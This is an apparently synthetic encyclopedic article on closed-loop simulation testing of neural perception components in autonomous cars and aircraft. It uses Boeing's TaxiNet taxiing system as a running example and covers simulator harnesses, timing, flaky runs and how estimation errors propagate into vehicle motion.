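# Closed-Loop Simulation Testing of Learned Perception in Autonomous Vehicles and Aircraft

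## The control loop and what it means to test it in simulation

In closed-loop simulation testing, engineers test an automatic control system by connecting it to a driving or flight simulator. Each command the system issues changes the simulated vehicle's motion, and the vehicle's new position changes the sensor data the system receives next. They use this method on automated cars and aircraft that contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The learned component is usually a neural estimator, a neural network that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into an estimate of the vehicle's own state or its surroundings.

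Every neural estimator makes errors, and the size of a single error is a poor predictor of its consequences. An aircraft may drift a few centimetres and recover, or a run of errors in one direction may take it off the pavement. Closed-loop tests in a simulator show these consequences without putting anyone at risk. But the images and physics are computed, so the central question is what a simulated run can show about a learned component in the real vehicle.

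### TaxiNet, a running example

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes a version in which a forward-facing camera on the right wing supplies images to a neural network. From each image, the network estimates the crosstrack error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller converts these two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

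*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a 24-layer TaxiNet network that takes 360-by-200-pixel colour images. The paper checks the network against two looser limits from an industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, because beyond that it would leave the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction, because recovery from a larger angle would be difficult.

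TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy, and its network is small by current standards. Researchers still use the task because it is easy to state and hard to verify. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) transfers the task to a simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot with a camera. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks, includes a benchmark based on a network for aircraft taxiing.

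### One step of the loop

The loop has four parts. The scene and the sensor together produce an image. The neural estimator turns the image into an estimate of the state, and the controller turns the estimate into a command. The vehicle dynamics, the physical laws of the vehicle's motion, then determine the next state. Write $s_t$ for the true state at step $t$ (for TaxiNet, the true crosstrack and heading errors) and $\xi_t$ for everything else that affects the image, such as light and weather. One step is then:

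$$
\begin{aligned}
I_t &= c(s_t, \xi_t) && \text{image from state and conditions}\\
\hat{s}_t &= n(I_t) && \text{estimate from image}\\
u_t &= k(\hat{s}_t) && \text{command from estimate}\\
s_{t+1} &= f(s_t, u_t) && \text{next state from command}
\end{aligned}
$$

The controller $k$ uses the estimate $\hat{s}_t$, while the dynamics $f$ depend on the true state $s_t$. If the network were perfect, the two would be equal and the analysis could ignore the camera. In practice, the same aircraft position can produce many different images, because lighting, weather and temporary sensor faults all alter the picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore model the camera as a function from a state to a probability distribution over images.

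Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give concrete equations for a reduced version of the taxiing task. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at a constant 5 m/s down one runway, and a smaller network receives greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. With $y$ for the crosstrack error, $\theta$ for the heading error and $\phi$ for the steering angle, the controller and the dynamics are:

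$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_t &= -0.74\,\hat{y}_t - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}_t\\
y_{t+1} &= y_t + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_t\\
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the length of the time step and $L$ the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 m. Suppose the aircraft points straight down the runway but is 2 m to one side of the centreline. With exact estimates, and with angles in degrees, the steering angle is −1.48 degrees, which turns the nose back towards the centreline at about 1.5 degrees per second. If the network outputs 0.5 m instead of 2 m, the steering angle shrinks to −0.37 degrees and the aircraft turns back more slowly. A second later, the aircraft is in a different position than it would have been with a correct estimate, so the camera takes a different picture.

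Not every system has a separate estimator and controller. Some driving systems use a single network that maps images directly to commands, in which case $n$ and $k$ merge into one function. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, where aircraft taxiing is one of two case studies, write the step in this merged form. They also replace the single next state by the set of all states that could follow:

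$$
\text{next}(s) = \{\, s + \big(F(s) + B\,u(h(s,\xi)) + \epsilon\big)\,\delta \;:\; \epsilon \in E,\ \xi \in \Xi \,\}
$$

In this formula, $h$ is the camera, $u$ the function from image to command, $F$ the vehicle's motion without any command, $B$ a matrix that converts commands into motion, $\epsilon$ a disturbance such as a gust, and $\delta$ the length of the step. A simulated run uses one value of $\xi$ and one of $\epsilon$ at each step, so it follows a single path through these sets, while a proof of safety has to cover all the paths.

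The set $\Xi$ needs a boundary, since no camera-based system works in all conditions. Designers set it by specifying an operational design domain (ODD): the conditions under which the system, or its learned component, should work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, legally defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a given system was specifically designed, including limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several neighbouring definitions but left this one unchanged. The ODD determines which failures count against the system. If TaxiNet's ODD is daylight on a marked runway, a failure at eight in the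 morning counts against it, but one at midnight does not.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the inputs are fixed beforehand. Engineers feed recorded images to the network and compare its outputs with known answers, but the outputs don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. The European Commission's regulation makes the same distinction for virtual tests. A closed-loop environment takes the actions of the tested element into account, unlike an open-loop environment such as a recorded traffic situation. A test drive in a real car is also closed-loop.

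In an open-loop test of TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their industrial partner, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 1.185 for the crosstrack output and 7.86 for the heading output. A crosstrack error of 1.185 m would be most of the 1.5 m that Boeing's requirement allows, but the average does not show whether the aircraft would stay within that limit. Errors that alternate between left and right may largely cancel, while smaller errors that are always in the same direction may not. The result also depends on which positions were recorded. If a pilot kept to the centreline while the camera ran, the recording contains no images from four metres to the side, where a system that has begun to fail will need good estimates.

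Open-loop tests have the advantage that they can use real images. A closed-loop simulation has to compute an image for whatever position the vehicle reaches. Even recent simulators that learn the appearance of a street from camera recordings produce synthetic images. Neither kind of test can simply replace the other. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, cites experiments in which some inputs caused failures in one kind of test but not the other.

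### Which parts are real

Several kinds of test fall between a pure simulation and a drive on a public road, combining real and simulated parts. Engineers name each kind after the real part they put "in the loop".

| Arrangement | What is real | What the simulation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing: even the driving logic is a simplified model on an ordinary computer | Scene, sensors, driving logic and vehicle |
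| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software, often close to its final version, on an ordinary computer | Scene, sensors and vehicle |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The final hardware of one vehicle subsystem, such as the control computer, running the final software | The signals to and from that hardware |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole vehicle, on a test bed or a test track | Part or all of the surroundings |

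The 2020 TaxiNet tests count as software-in-the-loop tests. The network and the controller ran as programs, and X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, rendered the camera images and computed the aircraft's motion.

The labels do not fully specify a test, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. A hardware-in-the-loop bench can pass rendered images straight to the control computer, or it can display them on a screen in front of a real camera. Only the second arrangement exercises the lens and the image sensor, yet both carry the same label. A vehicle-in-the-loop test may likewise combine real cameras with virtual traffic, or bypass the cameras altogether. The survey therefore records separately, for each of six components, whether it was real or simulated:

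- the scenario, meaning the road and the environmental conditions;
- the actors, meaning other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists;
- perception, in the narrow sense of the sensing and the data that reach the system;
- localisation, the estimation of the vehicle's own position and state;
- actuation, meaning steering, braking, throttle and the vehicle's dynamics;
- the control computer and the driving software.

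The evidence a closed-loop test gives about a failure depends on whether the parts that could cause that failure are real or modelled well. For a network that misreads shadows, realistic lighting matters more than realistic tyres. Adding physical parts therefore does not necessarily improve the evidence. Small-scale cars such as the DonkeyCar have real cameras, computers and motors and can run physical closed-loop experiments cheaply, but their success does not establish that a full-size car would behave the same way.

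### Why engineers simulate

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define safety validation as the process of ensuring that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment. Doing this by operating the real vehicle and counting failures is impractical for road vehicles because of the distances required. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A single car driving day and night at 50 km/h would need more than two centuries to cover 100 million kilometres. A software change can also require new evidence. Flight testing has the same problem, because the rarer a failure must be, the more failure-free hours it takes to show that it is that rare.

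Simulation partly eases the problem because engineers can run many tests in parallel and go directly to rare situations instead of waiting for them. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, about 33 hours of taxiing, with times of day from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and weather from clear to stormy. They started the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. In some runs it left the runway, which no operator would risk with a real aircraft. Engineers can also repeat a failure with only one condition changed, such as removing the shadows, which they can't do in a real-world test.

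The other great advantage of simulation is access to the ground truth, the true state $s_t$. A simulator has to compute this state to draw the image, so engineers know it exactly at every step. On a real runway, they have to measure it with instruments that have their own errors. In simulation, they can compute the estimator's error $\hat{s}_t - s_t$ throughout a run. They can also repeat the run with $s_t$ passed to the controller in place of $\hat{s}_t$, as Fremont and colleagues did to find out whether the network or the controller was at fault.

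All of this depends on how well the simulator's models of the scene, sensor and vehicle match the real ones. The difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one, called the reality gap, can hide failures that would occur in the real vehicle or produce failures that would not. Under the European Commission's regulation, approval tests for a fully automated vehicle may include simulations but may not consist of them alone.

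## How the simulator, the network and the controller are connected

A closed-loop test joins three programs: the simulator, the neural estimator and the controller. They often run as separate processes, sometimes on separate computers, so engineers write a fourth program, the test harness, to start each run and carry data between the others. The simulator advances its clock in short increments called ticks. In a taxiing test like those on TaxiNet, one tick goes as follows:

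1. The harness sets the state. On the first tick it writes the aircraft's position and heading, the time of day and the weather into the simulator. On every later tick, the state is whatever the previous tick produced.
2. The simulator renders the camera image.
3. The harness scales the image to the size the network expects and runs the network on it.
4. The harness passes the network's estimates to the controller and sends the resulting steering angle to the simulator.
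5. The dynamics model moves the aircraft forward by one tick.
6. The harness logs the true state, the image, the estimates and the command, each with its simulated time. The log of a whole run is its execution trace.

The harness must log the state from which the simulator drew the image. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with its nose 10 degrees off the centreline moves about 9 cm sideways in a 0.1 s tick. If the harness reads the true position after step 5 instead of before it, a perfect estimate appears about 9 cm wrong.

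### X-Plane

X-Plane has its own pilot controls and display, so an outside program needs an interface to connect to it. Many researchers use X-Plane Connect, an open-source plugin from NASA's Ames Research Center. Before the plugin, according to Tech Briefs, researchers at Ames could not run detailed software-in-the-loop tests on control algorithms written in MathWorks tools. The plugin provides C and MATLAB functions that control a simulated aircraft and read its state over a network in real time, according to NASA's *ARC Code TI* catalogue entry.

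The plugin works through X-Plane's "datarefs", which are named values for parts of the simulator's state, such as the aircraft's position or the weather. A program reads datarefs to get the ground truth and writes to them to change the simulated world. Fremont and colleagues used datarefs to connect X-Plane to VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions under which a system fails. A server in VerifAI chooses the values for each test and sends them to a client in X-Plane. The client sets up the scene, runs the test and returns the data VerifAI needs to check the specification. VerifAI sends test conditions once per run, while images and steering commands pass around the inner loop on every tick.

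Small mismatches in such an interface can look like faults in the network. X-Plane stores positions in its own map coordinates, but crosstrack error is measured from the centreline, so Fremont and colleagues converted every position to coordinates aligned with the runway. A 20 cm error in that conversion would make an accurate network look biased by 20 cm. Fremont and colleagues also noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only at settings of about 25% or higher. At a setting of 10%, the log would record rain, but the network would have received images of a dry scene.

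Programs commonly exchange data with X-Plane over UDP, a protocol that sends packets without confirming that they arrive. Fly Away Simulation, a hobbyist site, warns that packets may go missing or arrive twice, and that their arrival times are not a precise clock because X-Plane's output rate varies with its performance. A harness should therefore take its time stamps from the simulator's clock. New simulator versions can also break an interface. SISL wrote *XPlaneConnectX*, a replacement in Python and Julia, because the original plugin seems to have problems with X-Plane 12.

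Datarefs hold numbers, not images, so a test platform from Stanford University captures the X-Plane window on the screen and uses the capture as the camera image. X-Plane does not expose the equations it uses to move an aircraft, so the platform fits its own dynamics model to the simulated motion. With such a model, a harness can compute the aircraft's next position, write it into X-Plane and use the simulator only to draw the picture. The fitted model adds a second approximation, because it differs somewhat from X-Plane's physics, which in turn differ from a real aircraft's.

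### CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. Its server runs the simulated world, and client programs connect to the server to read data and request changes. The harness is a client that places a car on a map and attaches simulated sensors to it. TransFuser++, a neural driving system used in several CARLA experiments, receives data from a forward colour camera, a speedometer and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Other CARLA sensors have no counterpart on a real car. For example, a collision sensor reports contact with another object directly from the physics engine, so the harness can decide whether a run has failed.

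In asynchronous mode, the default according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server runs as fast as possible without waiting for the client. In synchronous mode, the server waits after each tick until the client orders the next one. According to CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019), the client does this by calling `tick()`, and the simulator updates vehicles and other actors in a strict order on each tick.

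The length of a tick is a separate setting. With a variable time step, the simulator adjusts each increment slightly to keep up with real time. *Configuring the simulation*, a page from the documentation for an older version of CARLA, warns that such runs are not repeatable. With a fixed step, every tick covers the same amount of simulated time, however long the computer takes to process it. Engineers who want repeatable tests normally combine a fixed step with synchronous mode. Scenic, the language Fremont and colleagues used to describe their runway scenes, has a CARLA interface that sets both when it connects.

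A fixed step must still be short enough for the physics. CARLA divides each tick into smaller physics steps and, according to its older documentation, allows at most six of them, each 1/60 s long. Together they cover 0.1 s, so a longer tick leaves the physics behind the simulated clock. In the newer documentation's comparison of a car's acceleration under different physics steps, the results settle only at 0.01 s or less. With longer steps, numerical error alone changes how the car moves.

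### Delay and frame rate

A real vehicle keeps moving while its network processes an image. If processing takes a time $\tau$ and a tick lasts $\Delta t$, the command at step $t$ rests on an image from $d = \tau/\Delta t$ ticks earlier:

$$
u_t = k\big(n(c(s_{t-d},\, \xi_{t-d}))\big)
$$

The vehicle travels a distance $v\,\tau$ in the meantime, where $v$ is its speed. For a delay of 0.1 s:

| Vehicle | Speed | Distance travelled in 0.1 s |
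|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 5 m/s | 0.5 m |
| Car in a town | 50 km/h | 1.4 m |
| Autonomous race car | 267 km/h | 7.4 m |

If the aircraft points 30 degrees away from the centreline, 0.25 m of the half metre it travels is sideways, which is one sixth of the 1.5 m that Boeing's requirement allows. The frame rate makes the information even older. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures per second and processing takes 0.1 s. Each estimate is then 0.1 s old when the controller receives it and nearly 0.2 s old just before the next one replaces it. By then the aircraft has moved almost a metre since the picture was taken.

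Actuators add to the total delay. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Technical University of Munich's race car, listed in the table. In its steering actuator model, the wheels start to turn after a fixed delay and then gradually approach the commanded angle. In many simpler vehicle models, they reach that angle immediately.

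In synchronous mode, the simulated clock stops while the network processes an image, so the network's delay has no effect unless engineers add it back. Even if the network took three seconds per image, the simulated aircraft would not move before receiving its command. Without that added delay, the test measures how good the estimates are, but not whether they arrive in time.

In asynchronous mode, the vehicle moves while the network processes its input, but the delay is that of the workstation rather than the onboard computer. For example, a network might need 10 ms on a workstation with a powerful graphics card and 100 ms on a flight computer with tight power and heat limits. If the simulation runs in real time, an aircraft flying at 5 m/s travels 5 cm during processing in the simulation, compared with 50 cm in a real flight.

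The problem gets worse when the simulation runs slower or faster than real time. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) gives the example of a weak computer that takes 10 seconds to simulate one second and a strong one that takes 2. If the simulator does not wait for the network, a processing time of 100 ms corresponds to 10 ms of simulated time on the weak computer and 50 ms on the strong one, so the network seems faster on the weak computer. BeamNG, another driving simulator, can run faster than real time in its *Deterministic Mode*. At double speed, the same network would seem slower, taking 200 ms.

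To account for the network's processing delay, engineers can time the network on the computer that will go into the vehicle and add that delay to the simulation. In synchronous mode with ticks of 0.05 s, the harness can hold each command for two ticks to reproduce a delay of 100 ms. Processing times vary, so a careful test includes the slowest measured times as well as the average.

### Connecting real hardware

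A hardware-in-the-loop test includes the actual delays of the vehicle's computer, so engineers do not have to estimate them. It also tests the cables, the message formats and the ways communication can fail. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, has a hardware-in-the-loop simulator for its Centaur, a twin-engine aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot at the controls. Aurora says the simulator contains a complete Centaur airframe with the same hardware and software as the flying aircraft. In a recent campaign, engineers tested the link between the aircraft's mission management system and Aurora's autonomy software, including how the mission system responded to delayed or corrupted messages. Aurora reports that communication remained stable and that gaining the same confidence without the simulator would have taken weeks of flight time. It adds that the simulator does not replace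 flight tests. The campaign tested data links, so it provides no evidence of how a neural estimator would perform in the Centaur.

The simulator cannot pause the clock on real hardware, so every tick must finish on time. Sagmeister and colleagues, whose driving software also runs in real time, use a vehicle model that advances in steps of 800 microseconds. Each step takes about 150 microseconds to compute on average, which leaves a wide margin. Rendering camera images takes far more computation than simulating the motion of one car.

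In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Framework for the Evaluation of Autonomous Flight Functions*, Pla Guerrero, Hegde and colleagues ran into this limit when they connected a real Pixhawk, a widely used drone flight controller, to a simulation of a small drone. Because the Pixhawk itself was not moving, they switched it to a mode that accepts simulated readings in place of those from its own motion sensors, barometer and compass. The Pixhawk sent motor commands to the simulated drone, whose new state came back ten times a second. To keep the simulation running in real time, the team switched off its models of gusts and turbulence, and rendered the camera images after the flight from the recorded flight path. An algorithm then estimated the drone's position from these images, but its estimates never influenced the flight, so the test was closed-loop for the flight controller but open-loop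 for perception.

Lowering the simulator's graphics quality saves computing time but would spoil a camera test. A manual for linking Embention's drone autopilots to X-Plane 11 suggests doing this on slow computers. The change is harmless for an autopilot that receives only simulated navigation data, but it would alter every image that a network like TaxiNet receives.

On a driving bench, the real part may be the computer that processes a car's camera images. In the car, the camera module sends this computer a stream of raw pixel values over a dedicated cable. On the bench, an injection unit replaces the camera. It converts each rendered frame into the image sensor's raw format, including the colour pattern in which the sensor records its pixels, and sends it at the camera's normal rate. It must also answer the computer's start-up and status requests as the camera would, or the computer may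 report a broken camera. The real computer runs its own image processing and network with its own timing. The lens and image sensor are still simulated, so glare or dirt on the lens affects the network's input only if the rendering software models it.

### When identical runs give different results

Repeating a run with one condition changed can isolate the cause of a failure only if the run would otherwise have had the same result. Many simulators are non-deterministic, meaning they can produce different results from identical inputs. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed.

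Some of this variation is deliberate. A simulator may draw the behaviour of a pedestrian or the noise in a camera from a random number generator. Starting the generator from the same number, its seed, reproduces the same sequence. The unintended variation is harder to remove:

- Several threads of a program run at once and finish in a different order each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, described below, counts event scheduling and communication delays among the causes.
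- Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different sums.
- A simulator that schedules events by the real clock depends on how busy the computer is.
- Game engines put speed and a good picture first. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) concludes that they are seldom deterministic.

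A neural network can make repeated runs differ even if it always gives the same output for the same image. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) tests a small wheeled robot in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, and lists the fluctuating execution time of the robot's neural controller among the sources of variation. If a command comes a few milliseconds later, it acts on a vehicle in a slightly different place, which changes the next image. Sagmeister and colleagues found differences among 30 repeats of the same run even without sensor noise. They attribute these differences to varying computation times, a numerical solver and software modules that run independently of one another.

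A controller often corrects small differences, but near a decision point they can grow. In one CARLA scenario from Osikowicz and colleagues, the car under test met another car at a four-way stop. Across ten repetitions, it sometimes crossed safely, sometimes got stuck and sometimes crashed.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati made the most extensive measurements in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. Each test had up to four requirements, such as staying in the lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict on the least stable requirement changed between runs.

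| Simulator | Driving system | Number of tests | Tests with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, several networks and a separate controller | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA | TransFuser, one network from images to commands | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, town with traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

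These rates remained after the researchers fixed the random seeds they could control and ran both simulators in synchronous mode. The networks gave repeatable outputs, so the researchers trace the variation to the simulators and their connection to the driving software. One likely cause is the random noise that both simulators added to every camera frame. The two BeamNG rows share a simulator and a driver, which suggests that traffic and a richer scene account for most of the difference between 74% and 1%. Amini and colleagues also suspect that Pylot's separate controller smooths out small errors that pass straight through TransFuser's single network. The comparison between Pylot and TransFuser is weaker evidence, because the two systems differ in many other ways and the researchers ran only a tenth as many tests on TransFuser.

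Osikowicz and colleagues later ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++. In 40 of them (31%), the number of violations of at least one safety rule differed between runs. This criterion is stricter than a change from pass to fail, so the figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. Collisions with other vehicles varied most, and collisions with pedestrians did not vary. In the least stable scenario, a software bug let the car drive through a solid street barrier in every run, and only the number of collisions the sensor reported varied, from zero to five.

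The same researchers found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter driving simulator. Even the vehicles' paths were identical. To get this result, they had to reset the simulated environment explicitly before each run, because otherwise something from the previous run carried over. The driving system used simple distance measurements instead of camera images, so the result doesn't show whether rendered images would be equally repeatable.

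Osikowicz and colleagues tested CARLA 0.9.10.1, and CARLA's developers have worked on the problem since then. The release described in CARLA's *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020) added seeded, repeatable traffic, which works only in synchronous mode. The next release made physics fully deterministic in that mode, according to *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021). The 31% may therefore overstate the problem in current versions. But Amini and colleagues still recorded changing verdicts with repeatable traffic switched on, so engineers should measure repeatability on their own set-up.

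### Working with the variation

Fixed seeds, a fixed time step, synchronous mode and a clean restart before every run remove much of the variation between runs. Under the European rules for automated vehicles, stochastic models should be repeatable. However, a fixed seed reproduces only one pattern of noise, and a system that passes under that pattern may fail under another. Engineers therefore use a fixed seed to reproduce and debug a failure, and many seeds to find out how common such failures are.

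The main remedy for the remaining variation is to repeat each test. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a trial of at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. Ten runs are enough to reveal frequent changes of verdict but can miss rare ones. A scenario that fails in one run out of ten on average has a 35% chance of passing all ten, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

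Repeating tests also changes how many failures a test campaign finds. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 that violated the requirement on distance to other vehicles when they ran each test once. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, they found 66. To save time, they trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests' results would vary between runs. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, ranged from 82% to 96%. Each classifier applies only to the simulator and driving system it was trained on.

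A report of the results should include the spread as well as the verdict. If $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the smallest distances to another car in $n$ runs of one test, Amini and colleagues measure the spread as

$$
\mathrm{SF} = \max(f_1, \dots, f_n) - \min(f_1, \dots, f_n)
$$

A car that always keeps between 3.0 and 3.2 m away passes comfortably. One whose distance ranges from 0.1 to 3.2 m may also pass every time, but a slightly different run could end in a collision.

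Some researchers discard flaky tests, but this can throw away real failures. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. In the others, which they advise engineers to investigate, the variation came from an unstable controller or small differences in how the car behaved. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses another way to sort flaky tests, by running the same test in two simulators and giving more weight to verdicts on which they agree. Agreement makes it less likely that a verdict results from one simulator's timing, though both simulators can share the same mistaken simplification.

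Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this variation between repeated runs is distinct from the reality gap but makes the gap harder to measure. If a simulated aircraft ends up anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 m from the centreline, a real taxi test that ends at 0.7 m is no evidence of a difference between simulator and runway.

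## How estimation errors become unsafe motion

The effect of estimation errors on the vehicle depends on their average size, how long each error lasts, whether errors in successive frames are in the same direction, where the vehicle is when they occur, and whether the controller's response reduces or amplifies their effect. The taxiing model of Katz and colleagues is simple enough that all of these effects can be calculated.

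### One error size, many outcomes

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight along it. Let $e_y$ be the error in the estimated position, in metres, and $e_\theta$ the error in the estimated heading, in degrees. The controller receives the true values plus these errors:

$$
\phi = -0.74\,(y + e_y) - 0.44\,(\theta + e_\theta)
$$

If the errors are constant, the aircraft eventually settles on a straight path parallel to the centreline. Its heading error $\theta$ is then zero, and so is the steering angle $\phi$. Putting both zeros into the equation gives the distance at which it settles:

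$$
y_{\text{settled}} = -e_y - \frac{0.44}{0.74}\,e_\theta \approx -e_y - 0.59\,e_\theta
$$

A constant error of 3 m in the position estimate leaves the aircraft 3 m from the centreline, twice the 1.5 m that Boeing's requirement allows. The controller does not correct this offset because the estimated position there is zero. Even with perfect position estimates, a constant error of 2.5 degrees in the heading estimate makes the aircraft settle 1.49 m from the centreline, just within the limit.

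Short errors do much less harm. The table shows how far the aircraft strays when a 3 m position error lasts for different lengths of time, with ten estimates per second and no other errors.

| Error in the estimated position | Largest distance from the centreline |
|---|---|
| 3 m for one frame (0.1 s) | 3 cm |
| 3 m for 1 s | 31 cm |
| 3 m for 5 s | 1.4 m |
| 3 m for 10 s | 2.4 m |
| 3 m throughout | 3 m |
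| 3 m throughout, but changing sign with every frame | Less than 2 cm |

The last two rows have the same mean absolute error, 3 m, but one aircraft exceeds Boeing's limit and the other barely moves sideways. This is because a wrong estimate changes the steering angle, which gradually changes the heading, which gradually changes the position. After a single bad frame, the nose has turned by only 0.2 degrees, and the controller starts to correct this as soon as the estimates are right again. With a lasting error, the sideways deviation builds up and passes 1.5 m after slightly more than five seconds.

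Real errors are rarely constant or perfectly alternating. Suppose the error in the position estimate varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3 m. If each frame's error is independent of the last, the aircraft's position varies with a standard deviation of only 0.26 m. If the errors change slowly, so that the correlation between them takes five seconds to fall to about 37%, the aircraft's position varies with a standard deviation of 2.1 m. Averaging the error over single images gives the same result in both cases. Slowly changing errors are the more realistic assumption for a camera because consecutive frames look almost alike, so a shadow that causes an error in one frame will often cause a similar error in the next.

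Intermittent errors can also do harm if they point in the same direction. An error of 3 m in every fourth frame has about the same effect as a constant error of 0.75 m. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked the camera images of two driving systems in CARLA and found that intermittent disturbances were enough to cause severe driving failures.

### Where the error occurs and how the controller responds

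In the model of Katz and colleagues, the edges of the runway are 10 m from the centreline. Suppose the aircraft is 8 m from the centreline and pointing 24 degrees outwards. With exact estimates, it turns back at about 9.9 m and stays on the runway. If the network estimates that it is 3 m closer to the centreline than it really is, the controller steers less sharply, and the aircraft crosses the edge in under two seconds. If the aircraft had been on the centreline, the same error would have moved it about 60 cm in two seconds.

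In these examples the error doesn't depend on the aircraft's motion. When it does, the controller may fail to correct a deviation or may even enlarge it. For example, if a network's heading output is stuck at zero, the control law loses the damping that normally keeps the aircraft from overshooting the centreline. An aircraft that starts 2 m to one side then swings to 2 m on the other side and back about every 25 seconds. An open-loop test could easily miss this fault. If the pilot who recorded the test images kept the aircraft's heading within one degree of the centreline, a network that always outputs zero would have an average heading error below one degree.

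A network that swaps left and right is worse. At 10 cm from the centreline, its position error is only 20 cm, a fifteenth of the harmless one-frame error in the table, but it makes the controller steer away from the centreline. The distance from the centreline then doubles about every six seconds and passes 1.5 m after about 25 seconds.

### Studies that compared open-loop and closed-loop results

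Researchers on automated driving, who usually call open-loop tests "offline" and closed-loop tests "online", have measured how well open-loop scores predict driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 networks to map a camera image and a navigation command, such as "turn left at the next intersection", to a steering angle. The networks differed in training data, size and training method. Each was saved at several stages of training, and every saved version went through two tests. The open-loop test compared its steering with that of an automated expert driver on recorded images. In the closed-loop test, it steered through 25 trips in a CARLA town with other traffic, while the expert supplied the throttle and brake.

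They then calculated the correlation between the open-loop error and the share of trips completed, in a town and weather absent from the training data. The absolute value of a correlation ranges from 0, meaning no linear relation, to 1, meaning a perfect one. For the mean squared steering error, the usual measure, it was only 0.39. Two networks both had a mean squared error of 0.0066 in the unfamiliar town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network made a large, brief mistake in a turn. It crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

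The choice of test images made a large difference. When Codevilla and colleagues added steering disturbances to the recorded drives, so that the recordings included recoveries, the correlation rose to 0.54. When they used images from two extra cameras, facing 30 degrees to the left and right, it rose to 0.77. Both changes add views that a car has after leaving the expert's path. For the taxiing task, the equivalent is a set of images from positions and headings all over the runway. Katz and colleagues collected such a set to train a generative model of the camera. The set covers 10,000 states, up to 11 m from the centreline and with headings up to 30 degrees either way.

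Codevilla and colleagues also tried other ways to calculate the error. One, the quantised classification error, sorts steering angles into left, straight and right and counts how often the network picks the wrong group. Another, the thresholded relative error, counts the frames in which the error exceeds a set fraction of the correct steering angle. Both correlated better with success than the mean squared error did. The researchers picked the best driver among variants of a network in 10 of 12 comparisons using the thresholded relative error, against 6 of 12 using the mean squared error.

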